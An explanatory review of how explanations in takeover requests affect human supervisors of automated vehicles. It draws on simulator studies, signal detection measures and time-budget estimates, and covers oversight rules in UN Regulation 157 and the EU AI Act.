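# Explanations under time pressure for humans supervising autonomous agents

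## What does a supervisor have to do in the seconds before taking over?

Many autonomous cars, drones and software agents work with little help but still need a person who can step in when they reach their limits. This person, the supervisor, watches or answers for the system and can stop it, correct it or take control. In a takeover, control passes from the system to the supervisor. A takeover request is the signal to take control, and it may be only an alert, such as a buzz or a chime. An explanation is any information beyond that alert about what the system perceives, why it is acting or requesting help, or what will happen next. Supervisors often have only seconds to use an explanation, and researchers disagree about how much it helps in that time.

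For *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues put 25 people through two versions of a takeover in a driving simulator. The driver is playing Angry Birds on a tablet while the car drives itself at 110 km/h in the right lane of a two-lane highway. A tractor ahead is doing 58 km/h. Twelve seconds before the car would hit it, motors in the seat start to vibrate, and the driver has to take over. The driver can brake or move into the left lane, where a group of cars is coming up at 150 km/h. In one version, the first of them is 165 metres back and needs about 15 seconds to draw level, so there is time to pull out ahead of it. In the other, it is only 50 metres back and will draw level in about 4.5 seconds, so the driver must slow down and let the group pass.

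The simulated car had conditional automation, which is Level 3 on the 0-to-5 scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person doesn't have to watch it but must respond to a takeover request. At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and corrects the system's mistakes.

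SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the word "supervise" only for Levels 1 and 2 of driving automation. At Level 3 it asks only for "receptivity", which it compares to noticing a fire alarm without having watched for it. The Level 3 driver is still a supervisor in the wider sense, since the car depends on that driver when it reaches its limits, but may have to take over without having watched the road. Some takeovers also come without a request. If a front tyre bursts, SAE expects the Level 3 driver to feel the car pull to one side and act on that.

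### From the alert to the action

The driver with the tablet must notice the vibration, look up, read the scene, choose between braking and changing lane, move hands and feet to the controls, and then check that the manoeuvre is working. Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) group this work into perception, awareness, decision and action in *PADA-AD Test*, a standard simulator test they developed for the German car industry. They add that parts of it may run in parallel. For example, a driver can reach for the wheel while still checking the mirror.

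Reading the scene means building situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels. The driver has to perceive what is there (a tractor, some cars in the mirror), understand what it means (the tractor is slow and the gap is closing) and anticipate what comes next (the cars will be alongside in four or five seconds). A driver can see the cars and still misjudge when they will arrive.

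In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided what automation can do for people into four stages that run along similar lines: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A machine can do a lot at one stage and little at another. This matters for takeovers because a car at its limits has lost only the last stage. It can no longer drive safely, yet its sensors may still pick out the tractor, measure the gap in the next lane and work out which manoeuvre would fit. Stanton and colleagues built their displays on that observation. Every driver got the seat vibration, and in three of the four conditions an image also appeared over the road:

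| Condition | What the driver saw | Stage supported |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing beyond the real scene | Acquiring information, at a low level |
| Sphere | A blue sphere around the slow vehicle | Acquiring information, at a high level |
| Carpet | A green carpet in a free left lane, or a red barrier along the lane markings | Analysing information |
| Arrow | A green arrow to the left, or a red arrow pointing backwards | Selecting an action |

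None of the images made the drivers start reacting sooner. The median driver looked at the windscreen about one and a half seconds after the request and had a hand on the wheel at around two seconds, whichever display was on. This is to be expected, because a picture on the windscreen can't help a driver who is still looking at a tablet. What a driver knows beforehand may affect reaction time, however. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness were quicker to redirect their gaze and to switch out of the automated mode, although awareness did little to help predict slower, more deliberate responses.

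When the left lane was free, the median driver took 6.97 seconds after the request to cross into it with the vibration alone, and 5.54 seconds with the carpet or the arrow. Drivers with the carpet or the arrow didn't look at the road or take the wheel any sooner, so they probably saved the 1.4 seconds while reading the scene and choosing what to do.

More information did not always help. The sphere marked the tractor that had prompted the request but gave no information about the lane beside it. When that lane was free, drivers braked needlessly in 33.3% of cases with the sphere, compared with 12.0% with the vibration alone. The researchers suggest that the sphere's meaning was unclear, or that people read it as a sign of danger.

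An explanation can help a driver decide sooner what to do, but it can't do much to shorten the time it takes to move a foot to the pedal. The median driver who had to brake did so after 3.04 seconds with the red arrow and 3.56 seconds with no image. The experiment provides little evidence about how explanations affect checking the result, because the images vanished once the car crossed into the next lane. About 70 metres after the request, drivers with the red arrow had their heads turned less far from the road ahead than drivers without it, which hints at a drawback. They may have felt less need to check the left lane, or they may just have been looking at the arrow.

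### When stepping in is the right decision

All of these drivers had to take over, because the car could not cope. Supervisors in general face a harder question, which is whether to step in at all. A system that looks as if it is about to fail may be doing fine. A good measure therefore has to count the times when a supervisor should have left the system alone, and there are four possible outcomes:

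| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention needed** | Hit | Miss |
| **Intervention not needed** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Intervention accuracy covers both rows of this table, plus whether the supervisor then does the right thing. The outcome names come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as whether a listener could hear a faint tone. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose the theory as a framework for people who must catch an AI system's errors.

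In the theory, each case gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Cases that need intervention give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so some harmless cases look more alarming than some dangerous ones. The supervisor steps in whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The supervisor's score depends on sensitivity, which is the ability to tell the two groups apart, and separately on response bias, which is the general readiness to intervene. Response bias depends on where the threshold is set.

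Both can be worked out from the hit rate H, the share of needed interventions that the supervisor made, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless cases in which the supervisor stepped in anyway:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If d' is 0, the supervisor can't tell the groups apart. The value of c is negative for a supervisor who steps in readily and positive for one who holds back.

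Suppose a supervisor watches a car that meets an object in its lane 200 times. In 100 cases the object is solid and the supervisor must take over. In the other 100 it is an empty bag, and the car can safely drive on. With a bare alert, the supervisor takes over for 50 of the solid objects and 16 of the bags. Now an engineer adds the words "Object ahead, risk of collision" to every alert. A different engineer adds a close-up picture of the object instead. The results, invented for the sake of the arithmetic, are these:

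| | H | F | d' | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Alert with warning words | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% |
| Alert with close-up picture | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 84% |

Both explanations raise the hit rate from 50% to 84%, so comparing them also requires counting false alarms. The warning words add 34 hits and 34 false alarms, because they make the supervisor more likely to react to any object, solid or not. The picture adds the same 34 hits and no false alarms, because it helps the supervisor tell a bag from a block of concrete.

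Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, regard this separation of sensitivity from bias as the theory's main contribution to psychology. In one of their examples, factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their bias changes and they become less willing to call an item faulty. That finding has led to remedies that would fail if the cause were a drop in sensitivity.

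A shift in bias can still be useful. If a missed solid object counts as ten times as bad as a needless takeover, the bare alert gets 516 penalty points (50 misses at 10 each, plus 16 false alarms), the warning words get 210 and the picture gets 176. Most of the reduction comes simply from supervisors being readier to take over. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who check AI-written work. It treats over-reliance, which is accepting a system's action or advice when it is wrong, as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. The right threshold also depends on how common real failures are, and when they are rare, false alarms pile up.

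A person who catches three failures out of three has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of cases, which turns three out of three into 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875. The formula for d' also isolates sensitivity only if the evidence in both groups follows a normal curve with the same spread, and as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, you can't tell from yes-or-no decisions alone whether it does. The meaning of c depends on what counts as a "yes". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct AI advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. A negative c there describes a person who goes along with the machine too easily, which is nearly the opposite of a supervisor who takes over too easily.

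### Taking over and doing the wrong thing

The choice of action needs its own score, because a driver who takes control on time and then swerves in front of a car doing 150 km/h still counts as a hit in the table of four outcomes. The usual timing measure is takeover time, which the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines as the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. In the simulator experiment by Stanton and colleagues, the time to the first detectable steering movement did not differ significantly between the displays, so timing alone would have missed any benefit from the images.

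Drivers did, however, choose the right manoeuvre somewhat more often with the carpet or the arrow than with the vibration alone. When the left lane was blocked, they waited for the traffic to pass in 77.3% of cases with the vibration alone, 78.7% with the sphere, 85.3% with the carpet and 84.0% with the arrow. When it was free, they moved over in time in 96.0%, 86.7%, 100% and 100% of cases, respectively. The experiment was small (the eight-point difference between the vibration and the carpet is about six manoeuvres out of 75), and the images were never wrong.

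The formulas for d' and c work here as well if "yes" means braking and the case that calls for it is a blocked lane. The braking rates for all drivers together then give:

| Condition | Braked, lane blocked | Braked, lane free | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.0% | 12.0% | 2.35 | 0.00 |
| Sphere | 86.7% | 33.3% | 1.54 | −0.34 |
| Carpet | 96.0% | 2.7% | 3.68 | 0.09 |
| Arrow | 96.0% | 6.7% | 3.25 | −0.13 |

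The carpet and the arrow helped drivers tell a blocked lane from a free one. The sphere made drivers more inclined to brake, much like the warning words in the invented example, but it also made them worse at telling the lanes apart.

After braking, drivers must also wait long enough before pulling out. With the arrow, they braked in 96% of the blocked-lane cases but waited long enough in only 84%, so in at least 12% of these cases they braked correctly and then pulled out in front of the traffic.

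An experiment can pick up such errors only if the right action varies from one request to the next and drivers can't guess it. The requests in the simulator mostly alternated between blocked and free lanes, which an attentive driver might have noticed. The test by Schömig and colleagues is stricter. Drivers get 12 requests in about 15 minutes, eight of which come 221 metres, or eight seconds, before a row of safety beacons across the lane. Drivers must decide whether to go left or right, whether to cross one lane or two, and whether to brake first for a car behind. The designers left the lane clear in the other four requests so that drivers would not learn to swerve at every alert.

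## How many seconds are there, and how many does a person need?

The time budget runs from the takeover request to the point at which the system can no longer cope or harm occurs. Drivers had eight seconds in the test by Schömig and colleagues and twelve in the experiment with the tractor. The takeover time uses up the first part of the budget, and the rest has to be enough for the manoeuvre. An explanation meant to affect the driver's choice has to arrive during the first part.

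### Why the average is a poor guide

Kexin Liang, Simeon Calvert and Hans van Lint reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found no takeover time that holds for all situations. In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies that they draw on, the average across 520 cases was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Traffic accounts for some of this spread. In one experiment listed in Liang's *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

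Drivers on real roads seem much faster. When four manufacturers tested self-driving cars in California, drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average, across 1,143 takeovers. These were test drivers, whose job is to watch the road and wait for the car to make a mistake, so a commuter with a laptop may be slower. Still, simulators may exaggerate takeover times somewhat. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* cites an on-road experiment in which people responded faster than in simulators, and other experiments in which they became quicker from one ride to the next.

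In a motorway experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, described by EE World, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from the automation when nothing critical was happening.

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning most are short but a few very long ones pull up the average. Suppose nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and a tenth, who has a laptop to put away, takes 9 seconds. Their average is 2.7 seconds, almost exactly the published figure. If an engineer allows 7 seconds, the average driver has more than 4 seconds left for the manoeuvre, but the tenth driver reaches the obstacle 2 seconds before touching the controls. A safe time budget has to be long enough for the slow drivers, and the average is a poor guide to how slow they are.

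### Five seconds or seven

Takeover time also depends on the time budget, because people hurry when they have less time. Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *"Take over!"* (2013), measured this in a BMW simulator. The car drove at 120 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane motorway while the driver did a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers had told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no watching. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal an accident, and a takeover request sounded either five or seven seconds before the car would hit it. Drivers could make an emergency stop or move into the free middle lane.

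When given seven seconds, drivers began to brake after 3.10 seconds on average and to steer after 3.65. When given five seconds, they began to brake after 2.06 seconds and to steer after 2.27. Drivers used between 1.0 and 1.4 of the two extra seconds before acting and kept the rest for the manoeuvre.

Drivers with five seconds reacted faster than those with seven, but they drove worse. They checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often and relied more on the brake, and three of them stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The evidence is thin, since the analysis covers only 28 drivers. Peak acceleration, a measure of how hard drivers braked and swerved, averaged 6.81 m/s² with five seconds and 5.67 m/s² with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

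A clearer result is that both groups handled the car much more roughly than people who had been driving by hand when they came upon the same accident. Their peak accelerations averaged 2.89 and 1.78 m/s². Seven seconds was therefore not enough for distracted drivers to drive as well as people who had been driving all along, but it became the most common time budget in later experiments.

Researchers have since recommended time budgets from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the scenario and on what they counted as a good takeover. The Delft review proposes that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then get worse once the budget is unnecessarily long, partly because a driver who can't see anything wrong may think the request is a false alarm.

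The rising side of this curve has more support than the falling side. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites a test of two-stage warnings in which people paid more attention to their other task when the interval was nine seconds than when it was seven. But in another study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang's thesis calls the curve a hypothesis that still needs to be validated and quantified. If drivers dismiss early requests as false alarms, an explanation could be most useful when there is plenty of time, because it can point to a problem they can't see yet.

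### Hands on the wheel and a picture of the traffic

A driver can be holding the wheel and still not know what is going on. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, studied 89 people who texted or searched the internet while a simulated car drove itself. They sorted the drivers into three groups by how they divided their attention in the minute before an emergency. The least attentive group looked at the road about once in that minute, and the most attentive about twelve times. In the emergency, a broken-down vehicle appeared in the lane while a line of cars filled the next one, so only braking could prevent a crash.

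On average the drivers had a hand on the wheel after 1.14 seconds, with no significant difference between the groups. Braking times did differ, at 2.31 seconds for the least attentive group and 1.63 seconds for the most attentive. Of the least attentive drivers, 45% crashed, compared with 15% of the most attentive. Only two of the drivers who crashed hit the broken-down vehicle. The others hit cars in the next lane, which suggests they reacted to the obstacle without taking in the traffic beside them.

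Building that picture of the traffic takes longer than grabbing the wheel. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane road, seen from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars around. The videos lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or about the same speed.

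| What participants had to reproduce | Viewing time after which they no longer clearly improved |
|---|---|
| Position across the road, mainly the lane | 3 seconds |
| Number of cars | 7 seconds |
| Position of each car | 12 seconds |
| Relative speed of each car | Still improving at 20 seconds |

Speed takes longest to judge because people have to find a car first and then watch it move. The experiment probably overstates the difficulty. The other cars' speeds were all within 9 km/h of the participant's own, whereas the cars coming up behind in the tractor scenario were 40 km/h faster. Participants also had to remember every car, while a real driver can ignore most of them. On the other hand, participants only had to watch and didn't have to find the controls or make a decision.

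For explanations, the order of the rows may be more useful than the exact times. A car's radar can measure another vehicle's speed almost at once, so the system may already have the information that people are slowest to work out. Drivers may also be poor judges of whether they have seen enough. In the videos experiment, people who felt they had enough time were not significantly more accurate than the rest.

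A driving simulator experiment points to a similar range. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers had 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds between resuming control and the appearance of a hidden hazard. Lu and colleagues report that these drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as drivers who had been in control throughout.

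Drivers' control is also unsteady just after they take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined data from two simulator experiments on city roads and found that steering and speed settled within eight to ten seconds. Heart rate and skin conductance, signs of stress or arousal, took longer. The time budgets in the studies it reviewed averaged six seconds, so many drivers would reach the hazard before their steering and speed had settled.

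Other methods give longer times. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. For over five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers in a study by Zhang and colleagues spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to resume their normal pattern of watching the road ahead.

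### What fits into seven seconds

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much explanation a driver has time for. The table follows an average driver with a time budget of seven seconds. The steering time comes from the experiment by Gold and colleagues, and the two earlier times come from a 2014 paper by Gold and Bengler, as summarised by Zeeb and colleagues.

| Step | Seconds since the request | Seconds left |
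|---|---|---|
| The request sounds | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| The driver first looks at the road | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| The driver's hands reach the wheel | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| The driver has read the scene, made a choice and begins to steer | 3.65 | 3.35 |

The manoeuvre has to fit into the last 3.35 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes an experiment that compared gaps of three, four, five and six seconds between the driver's first input and the obstacle. Four seconds was the shortest gap that kept collisions to the rate the researchers had set as acceptable. By that standard, the average driver is already 0.65 seconds short. There is no spare time at the end for an explanation, so the driver has to take it in while doing something else.

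Some of the steps overlap. Drivers are already looking at the road as they move their hands to the wheel, so they can also use the 0.9 seconds between the first look and the first touch to read the scene. A spoken message can start at the moment of the request, since listening requires neither eyes nor hands. Visual tasks are harder to overlap, because drivers can't check the mirror while they read a message on a screen. Drivers also have to choose a manoeuvre before they start it, although they can keep checking the traffic once they have begun.

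If the manoeuvre takes four seconds, a driver with a seven-second budget has three seconds to decide. The driver's eyes are on the road from 0.9 seconds, which leaves 2.1 seconds for looking. Zeeb and colleagues found that glances at the road lasted about 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds in an earlier study of manual driving. At the midpoint of 0.7 seconds, the driver has time for three glances. One must be at the road ahead and at least one at a mirror, which leaves at most one for a display.

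Speech gets a little more time. Suppose that the request begins with a half-second tone and that a voice then speaks at 150 words a minute, an ordinary pace for English. By the three-second mark it has said six words. The same calculation for other budgets, assuming that drivers with ten seconds look up as quickly as drivers with seven, gives these limits:

| Time budget | Latest moment to decide | Time for looking | Glances | Spoken words |
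|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.0 s | 0.3 s | 0 | 1 |
| 7 seconds | 3.0 s | 2.1 s | 3 | 6 |
| 10 seconds | 6.0 s | 5.1 s | 7 | 13 |

A trigger cue is a few words or a symbol naming the cause of the request. One as short as "thick fog" fits easily into seven seconds. A reason explanation such as "The cameras cannot see the lane markings because of thick fog" has eleven words and takes 4.4 seconds to say. With a seven-second budget, it would still be playing when the driver had to decide, while with ten seconds it would finish about a second before then.

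These are upper limits, because drivers also need time to use what they hear, and listening may distract them from reading the scene. They are also based on an average driver. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, a driver one standard deviation slower than the mean would have started to steer after about five seconds, leaving only two for the manoeuvre. Slower drivers most need help with the decision, but a longer message could delay them further.

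### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

One way round this problem is to give slower drivers more time. An adaptive time budget is the takeover time that the system predicts for a particular driver and situation, plus a buffer for the manoeuvre:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car could base its prediction on the traffic, where the driver is looking, and whether the driver's hands are free. The Delft review ranks the last two among the best-tested predictors. To find a suitable buffer, Liang and colleagues put 57 people through nine takeovers each in a simulator. The car was travelling at 100 km/h, and the takeover request always came seven seconds before a crash site. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did beforehand. After each takeover, drivers rated how it had gone and said how many seconds more or less they would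 have liked.

Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked harder, felt less safe and were more likely to want extra time. Takeovers went best when drivers had five or six seconds left after their first input. Because the time budget was always seven seconds, only drivers who took over within one or two seconds had that much left. The experiment therefore can't show whether having more time left improved their driving or whether quick drivers drive better anyway.

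The researchers derived a rule from the drivers' preferences. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds to it, and otherwise it adds 5.30. A driver predicted to need two seconds would get 8.35, and one predicted to need five would get 10.30. The rule has an odd drop just above three seconds, where a driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 but one predicted to need 3.1 gets only 8.40.

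The rule's average error from the drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget. This is a weak test, because drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, and a fixed budget of eight or nine might have done about as well. Preferences may also be a poor guide to safety, since people in the videos experiment could not reliably tell when they had seen enough. None of the drivers had an adaptive budget, so we don't know whether one would lead to better takeovers.

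Adaptive budgets also depend on the car detecting the problem early. At 120 km/h, a ten-second warning requires recognising an obstacle 333 metres away. Liang therefore limits the idea to foreseeable situations, such as roadworks, bad weather or the end of the stretch where the car can drive itself. If another vehicle brakes suddenly or something falls onto the road, the car has to brake or steer on its own.

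### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads without the driver having to watch. The original version limited them to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes when they need to stop the car. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand".

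When the car can foresee the limit, it must make the demand early enough to stop before the limit if the driver does not respond. When the limit is unexpected, the car must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent, with a vibration or other signal that the driver can feel. If the driver still does nothing, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins stopping, unless it has a severe fault. It must also make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent.

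These ten seconds are less harsh than the seven in a typical simulator experiment, where the car hits something when the time runs out. Under Regulation 157, the car keeps driving during the ten seconds and then slows down. Simulator results therefore apply most directly when the car recognises a danger too late or misjudges it. The regulation requires a picture of hands on a steering wheel but makes explanatory text optional, so a car can comply without telling the driver what is wrong.

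Liang and colleagues note that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds. The regulation applies in more than 50 countries and other contracting parties, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems because of weak demand, high costs and the narrow range of conditions in which the systems work.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations had approved it. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the countries that are party to the underlying agreement have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them do.

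The new regulation distinguishes automated driving features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from features that do not. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road. This makes evidence about takeovers more important, because a manufacturer that counts on a fallback user has to argue that this person can cope in the time available.

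Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

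Article 14 sets no minimum number of seconds. It requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a developer could provide the required stop button and still leave people too little time to decide whether to press it. The article does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval law, but the European Commission must take the same requirements into account when it adds rules under that law.

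An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and operating critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

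## What should a takeover request tell a driver?

A driver with a time budget of seven seconds can take in about six spoken words, or glance once at a display, before having to decide what to do. In that time, the car could name the problem, mark it on the windscreen, show whether the next lane is free or recommend a manoeuvre. The best evidence favours information about how to avoid the obstacle. Drivers can usually see the obstacle once they look up, but they need longer to work out whether there is room to go around it.

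### Marking the obstacle or showing the gap

In the tractor experiment, Stanton and colleagues compared three of these options with a seat vibration alone and asked drivers how useful each was. Each percentage below is based on about 75 takeovers.

| Display | Moved over in time, lane free | Waited for traffic, lane blocked | Needless braking, lane free | Usefulness rating (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
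| Vibration alone | 96.0% | 77.3% | 12.0% | 0.66 |
| Sphere on the tractor | 86.7% | 78.7% | 33.3% | 0.33 |
| Carpet in the next lane | 100% | 85.3% | 2.7% | 1.08 |
| Arrow | 100% | 84.0% | 6.7% | 1.16 |

The researchers ran significance tests on the timings and ratings but not on these percentages, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

The sphere may have done worse than no picture because it confused or alarmed drivers. Alarm seems likelier, since the researchers had given every driver a picture and a written description of each display beforehand. Drivers who are unsure may also brake to give themselves more time. The sphere may also have covered up "looming", the growth in an object's apparent size that drivers normally use to judge when to brake. However, the sphere grew as the car got closer, so it can't have hidden that cue completely.

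In another experiment, some drivers reacted to a warning picture much like the drivers who saw the sphere. *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021) reviews 25 simulator experiments, including one in which Lorenz and colleagues showed some drivers a red corridor over the dangerous part of the road and others a green path around it. A quarter of the drivers with the red corridor braked to a stop and never changed lane. None of the drivers with the green path did this, and they all took similar routes around the obstacle. The experiment had only 46 drivers, so a quarter of one group is a handful of people.

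The design of the tractor experiment may also have made the sphere look worse than it is. With the other three displays, free and blocked lanes strictly alternated, but with the sphere, two blocked lanes were followed by two free ones. A driver who expected the lanes to alternate would have been ready to brake at the wrong time.

Drivers made many mistakes even with the carpet. When the lane was blocked, a red barrier stayed along the lane markings until the last car had passed, but in about 15% of cases drivers didn't wait that long. Stanton and colleagues suggest adding speech to make such a display more forceful.

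### Why the first reaction stays the same

The researchers had predicted that the pictures would not speed up drivers' first reactions, reasoning that grabbing the wheel after an alert is almost automatic.

Other experiments with augmented reality, which overlays images on the driver's view of the road, show the same pattern. The review by Kim and colleagues covers four, including the one with the tractor. In all four, drivers began to steer or brake at about the same time with and without the images, but drove better afterwards with them. For example, Langlois and Soualmi's 26 drivers slowed less sharply when changing lanes and finished the lane change further from the last point where it was possible. Lindemann and colleagues' 18 drivers steered more steadily.

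### Do drivers still check their mirrors?

The most worrying result in the tractor experiment came about 70 metres after the request, when drivers had their heads turned less far from the road ahead with the red arrow than with the vibration alone. At 110 km/h a car covers that distance in 2.3 seconds, so the typical driver had just taken hold of the wheel and should have been checking the left lane. Stanton and colleagues suggest this may be attentional tunnelling, in which people fix on a display and neglect the rest of the scene.

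They tracked head movements because their eye-movement data were less reliable, but a driver can check a mirror by moving only the eyes. They also compared the two displays at every point along the road, which makes a chance difference more likely. If drivers with the arrow did check less, it didn't hurt them, because the arrow was always right. An arrow pointing into an occupied lane would be a much harder test.

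Other cues seem to encourage drivers to check for themselves, rather than giving them the answer as an arrow does. In an experiment by White and colleagues with 49 drivers, the message "Check for hazards" led people to use their mirrors more without delaying the takeover. Telpaz and colleagues used seat vibrations to indicate the direction of an approaching vehicle, and their 26 drivers changed lanes sooner and checked their mirrors more often.

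### Naming the place or the threat

Words can direct attention too. Wright, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Effective cues for accelerating young drivers' time to transfer control*, looked for ways to speed up takeovers after comparing four kinds of spoken alert in an earlier experiment. They randomly assigned young drivers to one kind of alert and tracked their eyes through six simulated scenarios. In each, the alert came as little as four seconds before a hidden hazard might appear.

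The first kind was a general alert. The second described the risky feature of the road and where it was, and the third named the threat and what the driver should do about it. The fourth combined the second and third.

Describing the place raised detection of the hidden hazards by almost 40% compared with either the general alert or the named threat. Also naming the threat brought no further benefit. This may be because drivers can't see a hidden hazard yet, so knowing where to look helps most. For example, if a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked lorry, "Parked lorry on the right" gives the driver somewhere to look, while "Pedestrian, slow down" could refer to any part of the street.

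A well-chosen phrase may therefore save drivers some of the eight seconds or more they otherwise need to notice hidden hazards reliably. But the experiment measured where drivers looked, and drivers who spot a danger can still respond to it badly.

### Reasons and outcomes

A 2024 simulator experiment with 20 drivers seems to show a much larger effect. The car was driving through a city at 50 km/h when it lost track of the lane markings 100 to 150 metres before a junction, giving drivers roughly 7 to 11 seconds before they reached it. A tablet, standing in for the car's centre screen, showed either a bare request, the reason for the failure, its outcome, or both the reason and the outcome. A takeover counted as successful if the driver then turned left, turned right or went straight on as the planned route required.

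| Message | Drivers who followed the route | Gain in self-rated awareness over the bare request |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 4 of 20 (20%) | – |
| Reason | 7 of 20 (35%) | 3.75 points |
| Outcome | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5.05 points |
| Reason and outcome | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5.65 points |

The rise from 20% to 90% was in how often drivers noticed and followed a route, not in how safely they took over. A driver picking one of the three directions at random would be right a third of the time, so drivers with the bare request did no better than guessing. The route was on the same screen as the explanation, so a longer message may have helped simply by keeping drivers' eyes there, which would be a disadvantage on a busy road.

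Results on reasons and outcomes also conflict. *Crying Jaywalker! Notifying Take-Over-Requests and Critical Events* (Pratticò, Valente and Lamberti, 2025) describes an experiment on spoken explanations of what a self-driving car was doing. Explanations of what was happening without the reason made passengers more anxious and did worst overall. Those passengers had nothing to do and wanted to know why the car was acting as it was. Drivers about to take over have a more practical need, which may be why the reason alone helped so little in the junction experiment.

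### Naming the accident

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers’ Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, tested a simple trigger cue, the words "An accident ahead". In a simulator, 31 drivers received a message 103 metres before an accident, a distance intended to give them a time budget of seven seconds. Two of the four messages began with the cue. All four described either the gain from slowing down ("slowing down = fewer collisions") or the loss from not slowing down ("not slowing down = more collisions").

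Drivers took about 2.5 seconds to steer or brake when the request didn't mention the accident, and were 0.88 seconds faster when it did. The gain or loss wording made no significant difference to their timing, but the loss wording annoyed drivers more, by about half a point on a five-point scale, and they liked those messages less.

The 0.88 seconds may not all be due to the words. In the versions that left out the accident, an experimenter pressed the brake as the message appeared, to imitate a car slowing down by itself. Drivers in a car that is already braking may feel less need to hurry. None of the drivers in the experiment had another task or other traffic to deal with, so they did not face the tractor drivers' difficulty in finding a gap. The experiment measured how soon people acted, not whether they chose well, so it does not show whether the words "An accident ahead" would help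 a driver who has to choose between braking and changing lane.

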